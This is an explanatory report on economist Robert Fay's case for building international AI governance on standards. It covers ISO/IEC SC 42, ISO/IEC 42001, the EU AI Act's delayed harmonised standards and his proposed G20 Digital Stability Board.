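# Robert Fay on international AI standards and the bodies that set them

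## Who is Robert Fay, and how are international AI standards made?

Robert (Bob) Fay is a Canadian economist and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Since 2019 he has argued that countries need common rules for artificial intelligence, data and online platforms, and that standards are the practical place to begin. A standard is a document in which experts set requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation, and companies mostly follow it by choice. Fay complains that many bodies write standards without coordinating, and that countries outside the United States, the European Union and China have little say over rules that end up applying to them.

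He came to this from central banking. According to the Bank of Canada, he worked for a decade as an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) before joining the Bank in 2001. In 2010 he became special assistant to the governor, which made him the governor's chief of staff. Aspen Digital's biography of Fay identifies the governor as Mark Carney, later prime minister. From September 2013 Fay was deputy managing director of the department that follows the world economy. His subjects there included the "global financial architecture", meaning the institutions and rules through which countries oversee finance together. Later he led the Bank's work on how digital technology was affecting the Canadian economy. His background shows in his proposal for a Digital Stability Board, an international body for digital rules that copies one the G20 created for finance.

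By the autumn of 2019 he was CIGI's director of global economy, according to The Irish Times' *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*. A year later he was its managing director of digital economy, a post he held until February 2024, according to the credits of Samson and Arcelli's CIGI conference report *The New Monetary Order* (2024). Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Bob Fay* lists his current position as senior fellow.

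Jim Balsillie, then co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, founded CIGI in 2001, according to *Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI)*, a profile by CSaP, a policy centre at Cambridge University. CIGI calls itself independent and non-partisan, and names Balsillie and the governments of Canada and Ontario as its supporters. The federal government still funds CIGI, and its *Grants and Contributions* database records a National Defence grant to the institute for 2025–26. Fay therefore advises the federal government from an institute that it helps to fund.

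He has made his case in short pieces, several of them for audiences of officials:

- *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework*, October 2019, his essay in the CIGI series *Models for Platform Governance* by Owen, Docquir and colleagues (2019). The Irish Times article is a shorter version.
- *Speaking points at UNCTAD* (2020), his statement of 16 October 2020 to an expert group of the UN's trade and development body.
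- An interview with Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy institute, from December 2020.
- *What Can We Learn from a Year of Intense Digital Dependence?*, a CIGI article, also from December 2020.
- *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* by Fay and Medhora (2021), a September policy brief for the G20. Rohinton Medhora was then CIGI's president.
- *A Model for Global Governance of Platforms*, a chapter in the 2021 book *Regulating Big Tech*, which Martin Moore and Damian Tambini edited.
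- An October 2021 newspaper article with David Dodge, a former governor of the Bank of Canada. It calls for industry standards for digital identification, among other things, as the law firm Bennett Jones summarises it in *Digital Money Is An Opportunity for Canada* (2021).

AI is seldom the main subject of these seven texts. Fay treats it as the middle stage of what he calls the data value chain, in which somebody collects data, algorithms turn it into information, and platforms deliver the result to people. All seven texts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

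### ISO, the IEC and the AI committee

The main formal committee for AI standards is subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of ISO/IEC JTC 1. JTC 1 is a joint committee on computing, run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) because the subject falls between the two. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. The IEC has a similar structure and covers electrical and electronic technology.

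JTC 1 set up SC 42 in 2017, and the new committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), delegates at that meeting responded to comments from ISO's management board on the plan for the committee, in part by adding societal concerns to the programme of work. The committee's remit has therefore gone beyond engineering from the start. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027.

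According to the business plan, SC 42 had 49 countries as participating members and 26 as observers by September 2025, about 15 per cent more than a year earlier. More than a third of these national bodies were from developing countries. The committee had over 800 experts, and about 250 attend a typical plenary, half of them online.

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) represents Canada at both ISO and the IEC. It is a federal Crown corporation, a state-owned company that runs at arm's length from ministers. The SCC puts forward Canadian experts and casts Canada's vote. Some of those experts hold influential posts. Paul Cotton, a Canadian, is convener of SC 42's working group 1, which handles the committee's foundational standards, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's list of SC 42 officers (2024).

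Fay's texts often mention two other organisations, which differ from ISO in their membership. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so its members are states, though it also admits companies and universities. A government that wants to negotiate as a government will prefer the ITU. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association of individual engineers, and people or companies can join its standards projects without a national body sending them. An engineer in a country with a weak national standards body can therefore join an IEEE working group more easily than SC 42.

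Fay and Medhora mention the ITU's work on facial recognition, the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems and the AI work of JTC 1, and write that such efforts "are not coordinated". That slightly overstates the problem, since ISO lists both the ITU and the IEEE as liaison organisations of SC 42, along with the OECD, UNESCO, the World Trade Organization and the European Commission. Liaison organisations have the right to follow the work and contribute comments, but they cannot vote, and liaison status does not oblige any organisation to leave a topic to another.

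### From proposal to publication

A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. In April 2026, Singapore proposed a standard for testing generative AI systems through common benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures (InDiplomacy, 2026). The committee's members vote on whether to take on a proposal. By June 2026, Singapore's proposal was an approved work item, numbered ISO/IEC 42119-8.

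The project then goes to a working group of experts. According to ISO, each national body chooses whether to be a participating member, which votes as the work proceeds, or an observing member, which may follow the work and comment. One expert, the project editor, maintains the draft. When SC 42 reappointed the editors of eleven projects in October 2020, four of the assignments went to British experts, two each to German and French experts, and one each to an Indian, a Japanese and a Chinese expert. Drafts circulate within the committee, members send comments, and the working group resolves the comments one by one.

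After that comes the vote that counts most, on what ISO calls the draft international standard. ISO's headquarters sends the text to every member body in the world for three months of comment and voting. According to ISO, the draft has to pass two tests:

1. At least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour. In SC 42, with 49 of them, that is 33 if all vote.
2. No more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, including those of countries outside the committee. If 60 countries voted, 16 against would sink the draft whatever the participating members wanted.

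A draft that fails goes back for rewriting, while one that passes gets a last review as a final draft before ISO and the IEC publish it.

Each country has one vote, so Canada's counts as much as China's. But the vote comes late, after the editor and a few dozen experts have settled most of the wording. By then, a country that sent nobody to the working group can only comment on other people's text. Drafting a standard is slow, technical work, and somebody has to pay for the experts' time.

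### Technical and governance standards

Fay and Medhora want both "technical and governance standards" along the data value chain, but do not distinguish between them. ISO's catalogue shows the difference. A technical standard deals with how engineers build, measure or connect a system, such as SC 42's standard on assessing how well a machine-learning system sorts things into categories. A governance standard deals with how an organisation manages the technology, including who assesses the risks, who signs off and what staff must write down. SC 42's standard on AI impact assessment is an example. Both kinds can appear under the same standard number. In the committee's series on data quality, part 2 contains measures of quality and part 5 contains a framework for governing it. A company could score well on the measures without having anyone in charge of its data.

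In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed 43 published SC 42 documents and 49 under development. The published count slightly overstates the committee's progress. Judging by their titles, eight of the 43 are overviews, and many of the rest are guidance or frameworks, which help people talk about the same thing but give an auditor little to check. Some of the more concrete standards are still being developed, including those for AI system logging and for the data that an AI incident report should contain.

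### ISO/IEC 42001, from document to obligation

ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is the best example of a governance standard and of how a voluntary text can gain force. A management system is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines. A company that adopts the standard must write an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard contains no accuracy threshold and no test that a model must pass.

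The standard took just over four years to make. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in Tokyo in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and assigned it to working group 1 that October. The 51-page text came out on 18 December 2023, according to the IEC (2023). ChatGPT had appeared a year before, and SC 42 has been slow to catch up with generative AI. It published its basic AI terminology in 2022, and the amendment that covers generative AI was still a draft in June 2026.

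At first, ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. A company can buy it and apply the parts it finds useful without telling anyone. If the company then wants certification, it hires an outside firm, whose auditors check its records and practices against the standard and issue a certificate if they are satisfied. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which means testing, auditing or certification that shows whether someone has met a standard.

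Firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 need checking too. In October 2022, SC 42 agreed to ballot a proposal for a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with requirements for these firms, but it published the standard only in the year to September 2025. For at least most of a year, then, a firm could sell certificates for AI management with no finished international rules specific to that job. National accreditation bodies, which vouch for certifiers, are still developing their part of the system, according to DQS, a company that sells this certification. DQS also describes the certificate as "rapidly becoming a recognized means" of showing responsible AI governance, but that claim is marketing until there are numbers to support it. Its admission about accreditation is more believable because it does not help the company sell certificates.

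People can also easily read too much into a certificate, which covers only how an organisation runs its AI work. A firm could hold one and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates, although its auditors should have found a record that somebody had looked into the risk.

Buyers can reduce suppliers' choice about whether to adopt a standard. If a hospital or ministry requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification in a tender, every supplier that wants the contract needs the certificate, even if no legislature has made it mandatory. Large customers can also require certification from their suppliers, who can then require it from their own.

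Standards do not become law automatically, but Fay and Medhora observe that they are often later written into regulations and treaties. When the European Commission formally cites a European standard under an EU law, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. An ISO text gains that status only if the European standards bodies adopt it, or a version of it, and the Commission then cites it. SC 42 already works with its European counterpart. In October 2022 it set up a group to look for projects they could develop jointly, and the two are now balloting a series on the functional safety of AI systems together.

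Governments elsewhere have a treaty reason to check ISO's catalogue before writing their own rules. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members that regulate products to use relevant international standards as a basis for their regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

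## Why does Fay want AI governance to begin with standards?

Fay's main reason is timing. In their 2021 brief for the G20's think tank group, Fay and Medhora make the case in one sentence, which contains three claims:

1. Laws and regulations usually lag behind technology.
2. Standards and soft law can help to fill the gap. Soft law means principles, codes and standards that guide conduct without binding anyone legally.
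3. Governments tend to write standards into regulations later, and to refer to them in treaties.

Fay concludes that a new international body for digital rules could start by coordinating the organisations that write standards. He doesn't explain why, but he seems to think that whoever coordinates standards now will shape later laws. He cites no evidence for any of this, and the claim that standards can fill the gap needs it most.

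Fay also thinks that others make rules while legislatures catch up. In The Science of Where Magazine's *Towards the Digital Stability Board for a digital Bretton Woods*, an interview from the pandemic, he complains that platforms write their own codes of conduct and decide how to enforce them, and asks why they should be "judge and jury". Similarly, he asks what input countries outside the EU had into the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which people were discussing as a global standard.

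In Gateway House's *India & Canada* (2020), Fay calls the regulation of AI "chaotic" and says that many firms like it that way because they escape scrutiny. His remedy is global rules on how companies use and protect data, who controls it, and whether people can move it elsewhere. He says that "we can do this by setting standards".

Fay uses the word "standard" loosely here. The GDPR is a statute, so regulators can fine companies that break it, but an ISO document gives nobody that power. Some of what he wants from standards, including some items on his list of the standards needed, requires law.

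### The list of needed standards

Fay and Medhora go along the data value chain and name what needs a standard at each stage:

- Data: control and ownership, portability, sharing, removal, tracking, access, use, quality, storage, encryption and anonymisation, and security.
- Algorithms: ethical use and bias, tagging, explainability (whether people can find out why a system gave the answer it did), interoperability, safety and risk.
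- Platforms: how content spreads, competition, privacy, interoperability and transparency.

Engineers could settle some of these issues, such as encryption and storage, in a standards committee. They could not settle ownership or competition this way, because any rule on them takes something from one party and gives it to another, and the losing party can ignore a voluntary standard. Portability needs both a standard and a law. A standard can fix the file format in which a social network hands over a user's photos and contacts, so that a rival service can read them, but it takes a law to make the network hand them over.

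### Bias in a hiring tool

Bias is the clearest example of how far a standard can go. Suppose a company uses AI to shortlist job applicants, and the system picks 200 of 400 applicants from the ethnic majority (50 per cent) and 35 of 100 from a minority (35 per cent). The ratio of the minority's rate to the majority's is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 may indicate discrimination, so this tool fails the test.

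A standard could specify much of this, including the formula, the stage of hiring at which to count, the smallest number of applicants that makes the ratio meaningful, how often to repeat the test and what to record. Two auditors in different countries should then arrive at the same 0.70. The standard could also describe ways to narrow the gap, such as rebalancing the training data or correcting the system's outputs.

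Whether 0.70 is acceptable is a different sort of question. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. One of them said that a system following the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom because of its equality laws. The likely problem is that the easiest way to reach 0.80 is to accept lower scores from minority applicants until 40 of them get through, and British employers are generally not allowed to favour applicants by ethnicity. SC 42 has avoided the dispute. According to Roberts and Ziosi, its technical report on bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. That is probably wise for a committee that needs dozens of countries to agree, but it leaves others to answer the harder question of what is fair.

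A standard also cannot give the company permission to run the test, which requires each applicant's ethnicity. EU law treats that information as sensitive data. Permission comes from article 4a, which legislators added to the EU's 2024 AI Act in July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may use such data to find and correct bias if it meets six conditions. For instance, anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

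This is an easy case because the tool sorts people into yes and no. If a recruiter instead asks a chatbot to summarise each application, there is no shortlist to count, and the bias may be in the adjectives used to describe applicants. Roberts and Ziosi point out that many existing bias standards were written for sorting systems, and that experts agree much less about what fairness means for generated text.

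### The existing bodies and Girard's proposal

Fay and Medhora argue that leaving reform to existing institutions would keep it "piecemeal". They complain about coordination, but do not criticise the work of the existing standards bodies. They name the ITU, the IEEE and JTC 1, whose work also covers big data, privacy, the internet of things and smart cities, as well as OCEANIS (the Open Community for Ethics in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems), a forum for discussing and collaborating on standards in this area.

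They also think the mandates of the IMF and the World Bank are too narrow. That criticism applies less well to JTC 1, whose remit is already wide, but no standards body on their list covers the whole chain from data ownership to competition between platforms.

Standards bodies were duplicating each other's work at the time. Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, a policy brief for European diplomats, lists the ethics projects then under way. The IEEE was drafting a standard on algorithmic bias while SC 42 prepared a report on the same subject. The IEC had its own AI ethics group, with two working groups, even though SC 42, which it co-owns, was writing an overview of ethical and societal concerns.

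Since then, industry consortia and government AI safety institutes have also begun publishing benchmarks and guidance that companies use much like standards. Roberts and Ziosi found experts who felt overwhelmed by the number of options, and a company can choose whichever is least demanding. Fay's complaint still holds on this point. However, the newer organisations work faster and closer to the AI developers, and a single coordinated programme might lose those advantages.

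The brief's remedy draws heavily on the work of Michel Girard, who, according to the Wilson Center's *Michel Girard*, is a senior fellow at CIGI working on standards for big data and AI. Girard argued in January 2020 that the digital realm needs its own standards organisation, with working groups and permanent funding. His model was the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules. Fay and Medhora credit the idea to Girard but would put a working group on digital standards inside their proposed Digital Stability Board, so that it answers to the G20.

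Girard's comparison with the internet holds for the items on Fay's list that require systems to connect, such as portability and interoperability. Networks that use different protocols can't exchange messages, so every company has a selfish reason to agree on one. The comparison is weaker for bias and safety, because a company that ignores a standard on bias can still have a product that works and sells, while the harm falls on the people it turns away. Roberts and Ziosi give this difference as one reason some AI companies stay away, and their interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standard-setting. A new organisation would need some outside pressure to bring companies in on bias and safety.

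### The EU's law came before its standards

Fay appears not to have restated the argument since 2022, so his response to later events has to be inferred from his earlier texts. The largest test of the argument has been the EU AI Act, where the law came first and the standards were late, the reverse of the order he described.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for high-risk AI, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards by then. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as technical specifications that translate the legal requirements, and European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. A joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, was responsible for the AI standards.

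The standards were due by August 2025. That April, Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026. In 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had written that progress was slower than participants expected because they struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. According to the standards blog adamleonsmith, the committee was among the largest and most diverse in memory, and the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

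By October 2025, the delay was bad enough for the standards bodies to change their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces that a draft could skip the final vote if it did well in the earlier consultation round, known as the enquiry. The committee would deal with comments from that round in the next edition. The standards bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary.

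The first standard, EN 18286, followed in the summer of 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the EU's official journal. It covers the quality management system that article 17 of the Act requires, which consists of the provider's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

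By then the EU had moved the deadline. High-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes part of the burden on companies to the "delayed preparation of standards" and to delays in setting up national enforcement.

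The Commission had wanted to tie the law to the standards even more closely. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission proposed the two dates as the latest possible start, with an earlier one possible if standards and guidance were ready. That would have given technical committees some control over when the law took effect. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

ISO/IEC 42001 took about a year longer to produce than the AI Act, which went from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to signature in June 2024. This counts against the idea that standards fill the gap. In Fay's defence, the Act's main obligations will not apply until December 2027, and ISO/IEC 42001 was available six months before the signature. Most countries still have nothing like the AI Act, and a voluntary standard may be all they have for years.

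The delay also supports Fay's claim about influence, since technical committees' late standards helped lead a legislature to postpone part of its own law by 16 months. It is weaker evidence about who would have that influence internationally. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 even though ISO/IEC 42001, another management-system standard, already existed. Roberts and Ziosi report that Europe will adopt some ISO/IEC texts directly but found others inadequate for the Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it also reviews each harmonised standard before citing it. An organisation that coordinated AI standards worldwide would therefore shape later law only where lawmakers chose its texts.

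### Adoption without a law

A voluntary standard fills a legal gap only if companies use it. According to the experts in Roberts and Ziosi, adoption of international AI standards is generally low, though companies are beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001. The experts thought regulation and certification could raise adoption. Relying on regulation is a problem for Fay's argument, because standards meant to make up for a lack of law would then depend on law.

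Certification could get round this, because customers can demand it even when the law doesn't require it. This has worked in industries where a few large buyers dominate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that it will work as well for general-purpose AI, because its customers are spread across the whole economy and few are powerful enough to insist on certification. Experts also worried that a certificate for a model would lose its value soon after the next update. A certificate for the organisation lasts longer, which favours governance standards over technical ones.

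ISO projects are also slow, running for 18, 24 or 36 months. Roberts and Ziosi find that even the faster routes are slow by the standards of AI, with less scrutiny and more risk that companies capture the process. They recommend that the traditional bodies stick to well-established problems and management procedures, and leave the detailed testing of new models to consortia and AI safety institutes. Fay could accept that division and still want somebody to coordinate it, but the formal standards bodies would then leave others much of the detail on safety and explainability, both of which are on his list.

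### Companies, parliaments and standards committees

Fay wants to stop companies from writing their own rules, yet large companies are powerful inside standards committees. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that Big Tech pays some people handsomely to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. A multinational can also place staff on several countries' national committees and so influence several votes at ISO. Small companies, civil society and poorer countries have less influence, and by one estimate a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process.

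Girard's permanent funding would help, and it is a better answer here than anything in Fay's own argument. Outsiders can sometimes take part already. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But wider participation slows the work. Some experts in Roberts and Ziosi said that new members, unable to attend regularly, had reopened questions the others had nearly settled. Fay needs standards to be quick for his argument and inclusive for his complaint about the GDPR, and it is hard to have much of both.

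Lorenz raised a more basic objection in August 2021, a month before the G20 brief, arguing that standards bodies "cannot cover gaps in policy making left by political institutions". The people who write standards are unelected, and most of them come from private companies. Lorenz argues that sending more civil servants would not fix this unless a constitutional body, such as a parliament, had nominated them. This comes close to directly contradicting Fay's claim that standards can fill the gap, although Lorenz also thinks that standards matter for human rights and wants diplomats to help make them.

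Fay's best defence is that he never proposed standards as a substitute for law. His article with David Dodge, as summarised by Bennett Jones, calls for new privacy legislation together with industry standards for digital identification. He told The Science of Where Magazine that governments should impose their own societies' democratic values on platforms, and his proposed board would allow for national differences. On this reading, a standard provides a common measure and each parliament decides what to do with it. That would work for bias in hiring, because engineers could agree on how to calculate the ratio and each country could set its own threshold. It would help much less with data ownership or competition, where engineers have little to standardise until a legislature decides who is entitled to what.

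## How would his Digital Stability Board coordinate the standards bodies?

Fay models the Digital Stability Board (DSB) on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate financial regulation.

### The Financial Stability Board

Before the crisis, the Financial Stability Forum was responsible for assessing risks to the financial system. Fay and Medhora call it a "talk shop" with a limited membership, and no country had to act on its recommendations. The G20 turned it into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a broader mandate to reform regulation, a steering committee, a full-time secretary general and a larger secretariat in Basel.

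The FSB can't force a country to do anything either, because it isn't based on a treaty. But G20 leaders set its objectives and expect progress reports, and its members can act on what they agree. Its plenary, which takes the main decisions, brings the people who write financial standards together with the officials who decide what needs a standard. According to Fay's 2019 essay for Owen and colleagues, the plenary had 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions, six from four international financial institutions, and eight from six standard-setting, regulatory, supervisory and central bank bodies.

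The FSB works in a cycle of looking for vulnerabilities in the financial system, developing policies to deal with them, and monitoring whether its members carry out those policies. Its working groups also include people from non-member countries that the policies may affect.

Fay thinks the big platforms resemble the banks of the early 2000s because they are a few global companies, lightly regulated and opaque, whose failures can spread through their many connections. In *The role of international policymaking and cooperation* (2020), his statement to the UN's trade and development body, he argues that countries able to regulate global banks and insurers can "certainly" regulate tech giants too.

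### What the new board would do

The DSB would have a plenary that meets about once a year and sets objectives. Most of the work would happen in working groups, where standards bodies, governments, regulators, civil society and the platforms themselves would take part. The 2021 brief gives the board five functions:

1. Coordinate standards, regulations, principles and policies along the data value chain, and also on social media content, competition and elections.
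2. Monitor whether countries and companies implement them, partly through existing exercises such as OECD peer reviews and the country assessments of the IMF and the World Bank.
3. Assess risks in the digital economy, including the unintended effects of regulation.
4. Try out new forms of governance, for instance in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products or rules under a regulator's supervision.
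5. Pass the results on to other organisations, and to countries with little capacity of their own.

Fay and Medhora also imagine a flagship annual report on digital opportunities and risks, like those the IMF publishes on the world economy.

The FSB, the model for the DSB, conducts peer reviews of countries, and the DSB would extend these to social media platforms. Fay and Medhora don't explain who the peers would be. If they are other platforms, competitors would be inspecting each other. A review by governments would be an inspection rather than a peer review, and would require legal powers.

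The same difficulty affects the third function, for which the board would need access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Fay and Medhora expect the platforms to oppose this, but point out that regulators of finance and pharmaceuticals already get comparable access. National law gives those regulators their access, because a bank needs a licence and a drug needs approval. Without a treaty, the DSB would depend on national regulators that have such powers and will share what they find.

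Countries could also adapt the board's principles and standards to their own values. Haggart's *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem* gives a reason to doubt that this can work. He adapts an argument by the economist Dani Rodrik and concludes that any two of democracy, national sovereignty and global platform governance can go together, but nobody can have all three in full.

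Fay could accept that and settle for less than full global governance, but he would lose some of the platforms' support. He told The Science of Where Magazine that even the platforms have called for global cooperation, because a unified regime would lower their compliance costs. Each national variation reduces that saving. He never says which rules would have to be the same everywhere.

### Algorithmic accountability, step by step

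Fay's list in both 2019 and 2021 includes algorithmic accountability, which means that whoever uses an algorithm can explain its decisions and must answer for them. He gives no worked example, but the board's process suggests what one would look like.

Suppose an online marketplace operating in 40 countries uses AI to suspend sellers it suspects of fraud, and suspended sellers can't find out why. To assess vulnerabilities, a DSB working group obtains a sample of 500 suspensions through national regulators and finds that 60 (12 per cent) were mistakes. The rate is much higher in countries for which the company had little training data.

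The working group then turns to policy and checks who is already dealing with the problem. SC 42 has a standard on AI impact assessment and is still writing one on system logging, which would let an investigator reconstruct why the AI suspended a seller. The board asks SC 42 to speed up the logging standard. If nobody is working on what the company must tell suspended sellers, the board asks the IEEE to write a standard on that, and asks both bodies to use the same definitions. Meanwhile, the plenary agrees on the principle that every suspended seller gets reasons and a review by a human. Countries set different deadlines for the company's review, such as three days in one and thirty in another. A few regulators try out the appeal procedure in a sandbox first.

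A year later, the board monitors the results. Countries report on their rules, and reviewers take a new sample to see whether the error rate has fallen below 12 per cent. The plenary reports to the G20, and whatever still doesn't work goes into the next round.

The plan's weak point is that SC 42's members could vote down the board's request, and Fay doesn't say what the board would do then. His texts also differ on how much of the standards writing the board would do itself. In 2019 the goal was to coordinate existing efforts and fill gaps, but the 2021 brief gives a working group a mandate to "set" harmonised standards. If the board wrote its own logging standard whenever SC 42 declined, it would become one more organisation writing AI standards, and Fay's original complaint was that too many were already doing so without coordination.

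### From the Grand Committee to the G20

The board, as proposed in 2019, would have started by documenting everything others were already doing and identifying overlaps, disagreements and gaps. Eventually it would have written a universal declaration on AI ethics, modeled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Member countries would have funded the board, with help from donations and unpaid work by working group members.

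Fay looked to the International Grand Committee to launch the board. The committee was an ad hoc group of parliamentarians from different parties and countries who wanted to regulate social media. At the time, it included 11 countries with more than 400 million citizens. In an Irish Times article published the week the committee met in Dublin, Fay called it a "natural springboard". By October 2020, he counted 19 countries whose parliamentarians had attended its meetings, from the United States and Germany to Costa Rica and St. Lucia. He took this as proof that cooperation need not depend on the big digital powers alone.

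Parliamentarians were a strange choice for a body modelled on the FSB, because they can question a company and shame it in public but can't commit their governments to a policy or pay for a secretariat. China was not on the list, although Fay describes it as determined to become a leading standard-setter.

The 2021 brief turns instead to the G20, which includes China and had already created the FSB. It drops the declaration on AI ethics and starts with a Digital Standards Working Group, for the timing reasons Fay gives for putting standards first. It also changes the board's monitoring role from following developments and advising on best practice, as proposed in 2019, to checking whether countries and companies did what they had agreed to.

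The exchange left out Costa Rica, Estonia and St. Lucia, which had sent people to the Grand Committee but do not sit in the G20 in their own right. This matters because Fay complains that most countries have no say. The FSB deals with the same problem through six regional groups, which bring in about 70 other jurisdictions. Fay's 2020 version included an outreach programme for developing countries, but outreach gives them a weaker position than a seat would. The exchange also removed the elected parliamentarians, whose involvement would have partly answered Lorenz's objection that unelected people write the standards.

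The longest version of the proposal is Fay's 25-page chapter in the governance reform section of *Regulating Big Tech*. The G20 brief, published while the chapter was forthcoming, cites it for the board's remit and for national variation. Fay appears not to have revised the design since. An article from ORF, an Indian think tank, repeats the 2019 mandates almost word for word.

### Bank supervisors and standards committees

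The comparison with finance is least convincing for standards. The FSB (2026) describes its members as national financial authorities, international financial institutions, groupings of regulators and supervisors, and committees of central bank experts. One of those groupings, the Basel Committee, sets the rules on how much capital banks must hold. Its agreements aren't legally binding, and some countries need new legislation to apply them, but its members are central banks and bank supervisors, so the people who agree on a capital requirement are largely the people who later enforce it.

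Few people on SC 42 are in that position. Its experts come mostly from companies, universities and standards organisations, and the national bodies that vote are often private. The American National Standards Institute, for instance, is a private non-profit, so an American official on the DSB's plenary could not dictate its vote. Companies could still ignore the standard after the vote.

One financial standard-setter, the International Accounting Standards Board, looks more like ISO. It is a private organisation with a seat on the FSB's plenary, and its standards have force because many countries require listed companies to use them. The DSB could work the same way if the governments on its plenary promised to cite the same AI standards in their laws and tenders. Standards bodies would then have a reason to listen to the board, since most of them want governments to use their standards. Fay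 doesn't spell this out, but it follows from his view that standards end up in regulation. Governments would have to agree on roughly what their laws should demand, though, and the EU has already found some ISO/IEC standards inadequate for its AI Act.

The G20 also had the advantage in 2009 of building on the Financial Stability Forum, while the DSB would start from nothing. A second advantage was that the G20 was acting during a crisis. Fay wrote in 2019 that the misuse of data could make the harm of the financial crisis "pale in comparison", but he offered no estimate, and no digital crisis has yet frightened finance ministers as the bank failures did.

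### A new institution or a network

Fay told The Science of Where Magazine that without coordination, companies would move to wherever regulation is weakest, as they do with tax havens. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) also warn of a race to the bottom in the Brookings Institution paper *Network architecture for global AI policy*. But they think it is too early to consolidate AI governance and would rather expand the existing loose network of governments, standards bodies, companies and experts.

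Kerry and colleagues' best evidence is the G7's response to ChatGPT. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and by the end of that year the G7 had a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Another 49 governments formed a group to support the code, and in 2024 the OECD developed a way for companies to report on how they apply it. None of this required a new institution. Kerry and colleagues add that a network has no single point of failure, because if two organisations try the same thing, one may succeed where the other fails.

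That argument works better for principles than for standards. Countries can live with dozens of similar lists of AI principles, but if two markets require incompatible formats for AI logs, a company that sells in both has to keep its logs twice. There is also considerable duplication among standards. Kerry and colleagues cite a British count of some 254 AI standards, published or in development, of which SC 42 had the most, with 29.

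They take the internet as their model because it has no central governing body, whereas Girard used it to argue for a new standards organisation. Both have a point. Nobody governs the internet as a whole, but engineers who need a protocol know to go to the Internet Engineering Task Force. There is no equally obvious place to go for an AI standard.

Fay and Kerry's group are closer than they look. Kerry and colleagues argue mainly against a central regulator of the kind OpenAI's founders and the UN secretary-general had called for, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Fay's board would be a network with a secretariat. It would license nobody and would leave lawmaking to national governments. The main disagreement is over whether the secretariat should have a mandate to decide who does what.

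Some of the companies that would have to open their algorithms to the DSB also help fund its critics. Brookings lists Meta and Microsoft as donors, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, where one of the co-authors works, lists Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Both institutes say donors do not influence their findings.

Fay had not fully persuaded his own colleagues either. CIGI's *Diagnosing the international governance issues created by the data-driven economy* summarises a discussion among 20 experts, 13 of them affiliated with the institute. The experts included Fay, Medhora, Girard and Andrew Wyckoff, then at the OECD and later one of the Brookings co-authors. They agreed that current arrangements were not fit for purpose and that the conversation should start with standards. They disagreed over whether to update existing institutions or build new ones, and some doubted that anyone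 could build new ones. The summary nevertheless concludes that a DSB "would nest many of the proposals".

### What became of the proposal

The G20 has not created a Digital Stability Board. It has also received more modest proposals, including the brief *Enhancing efforts at global digital governance*, which recommends a scientific advisory committee and a public-private task force.

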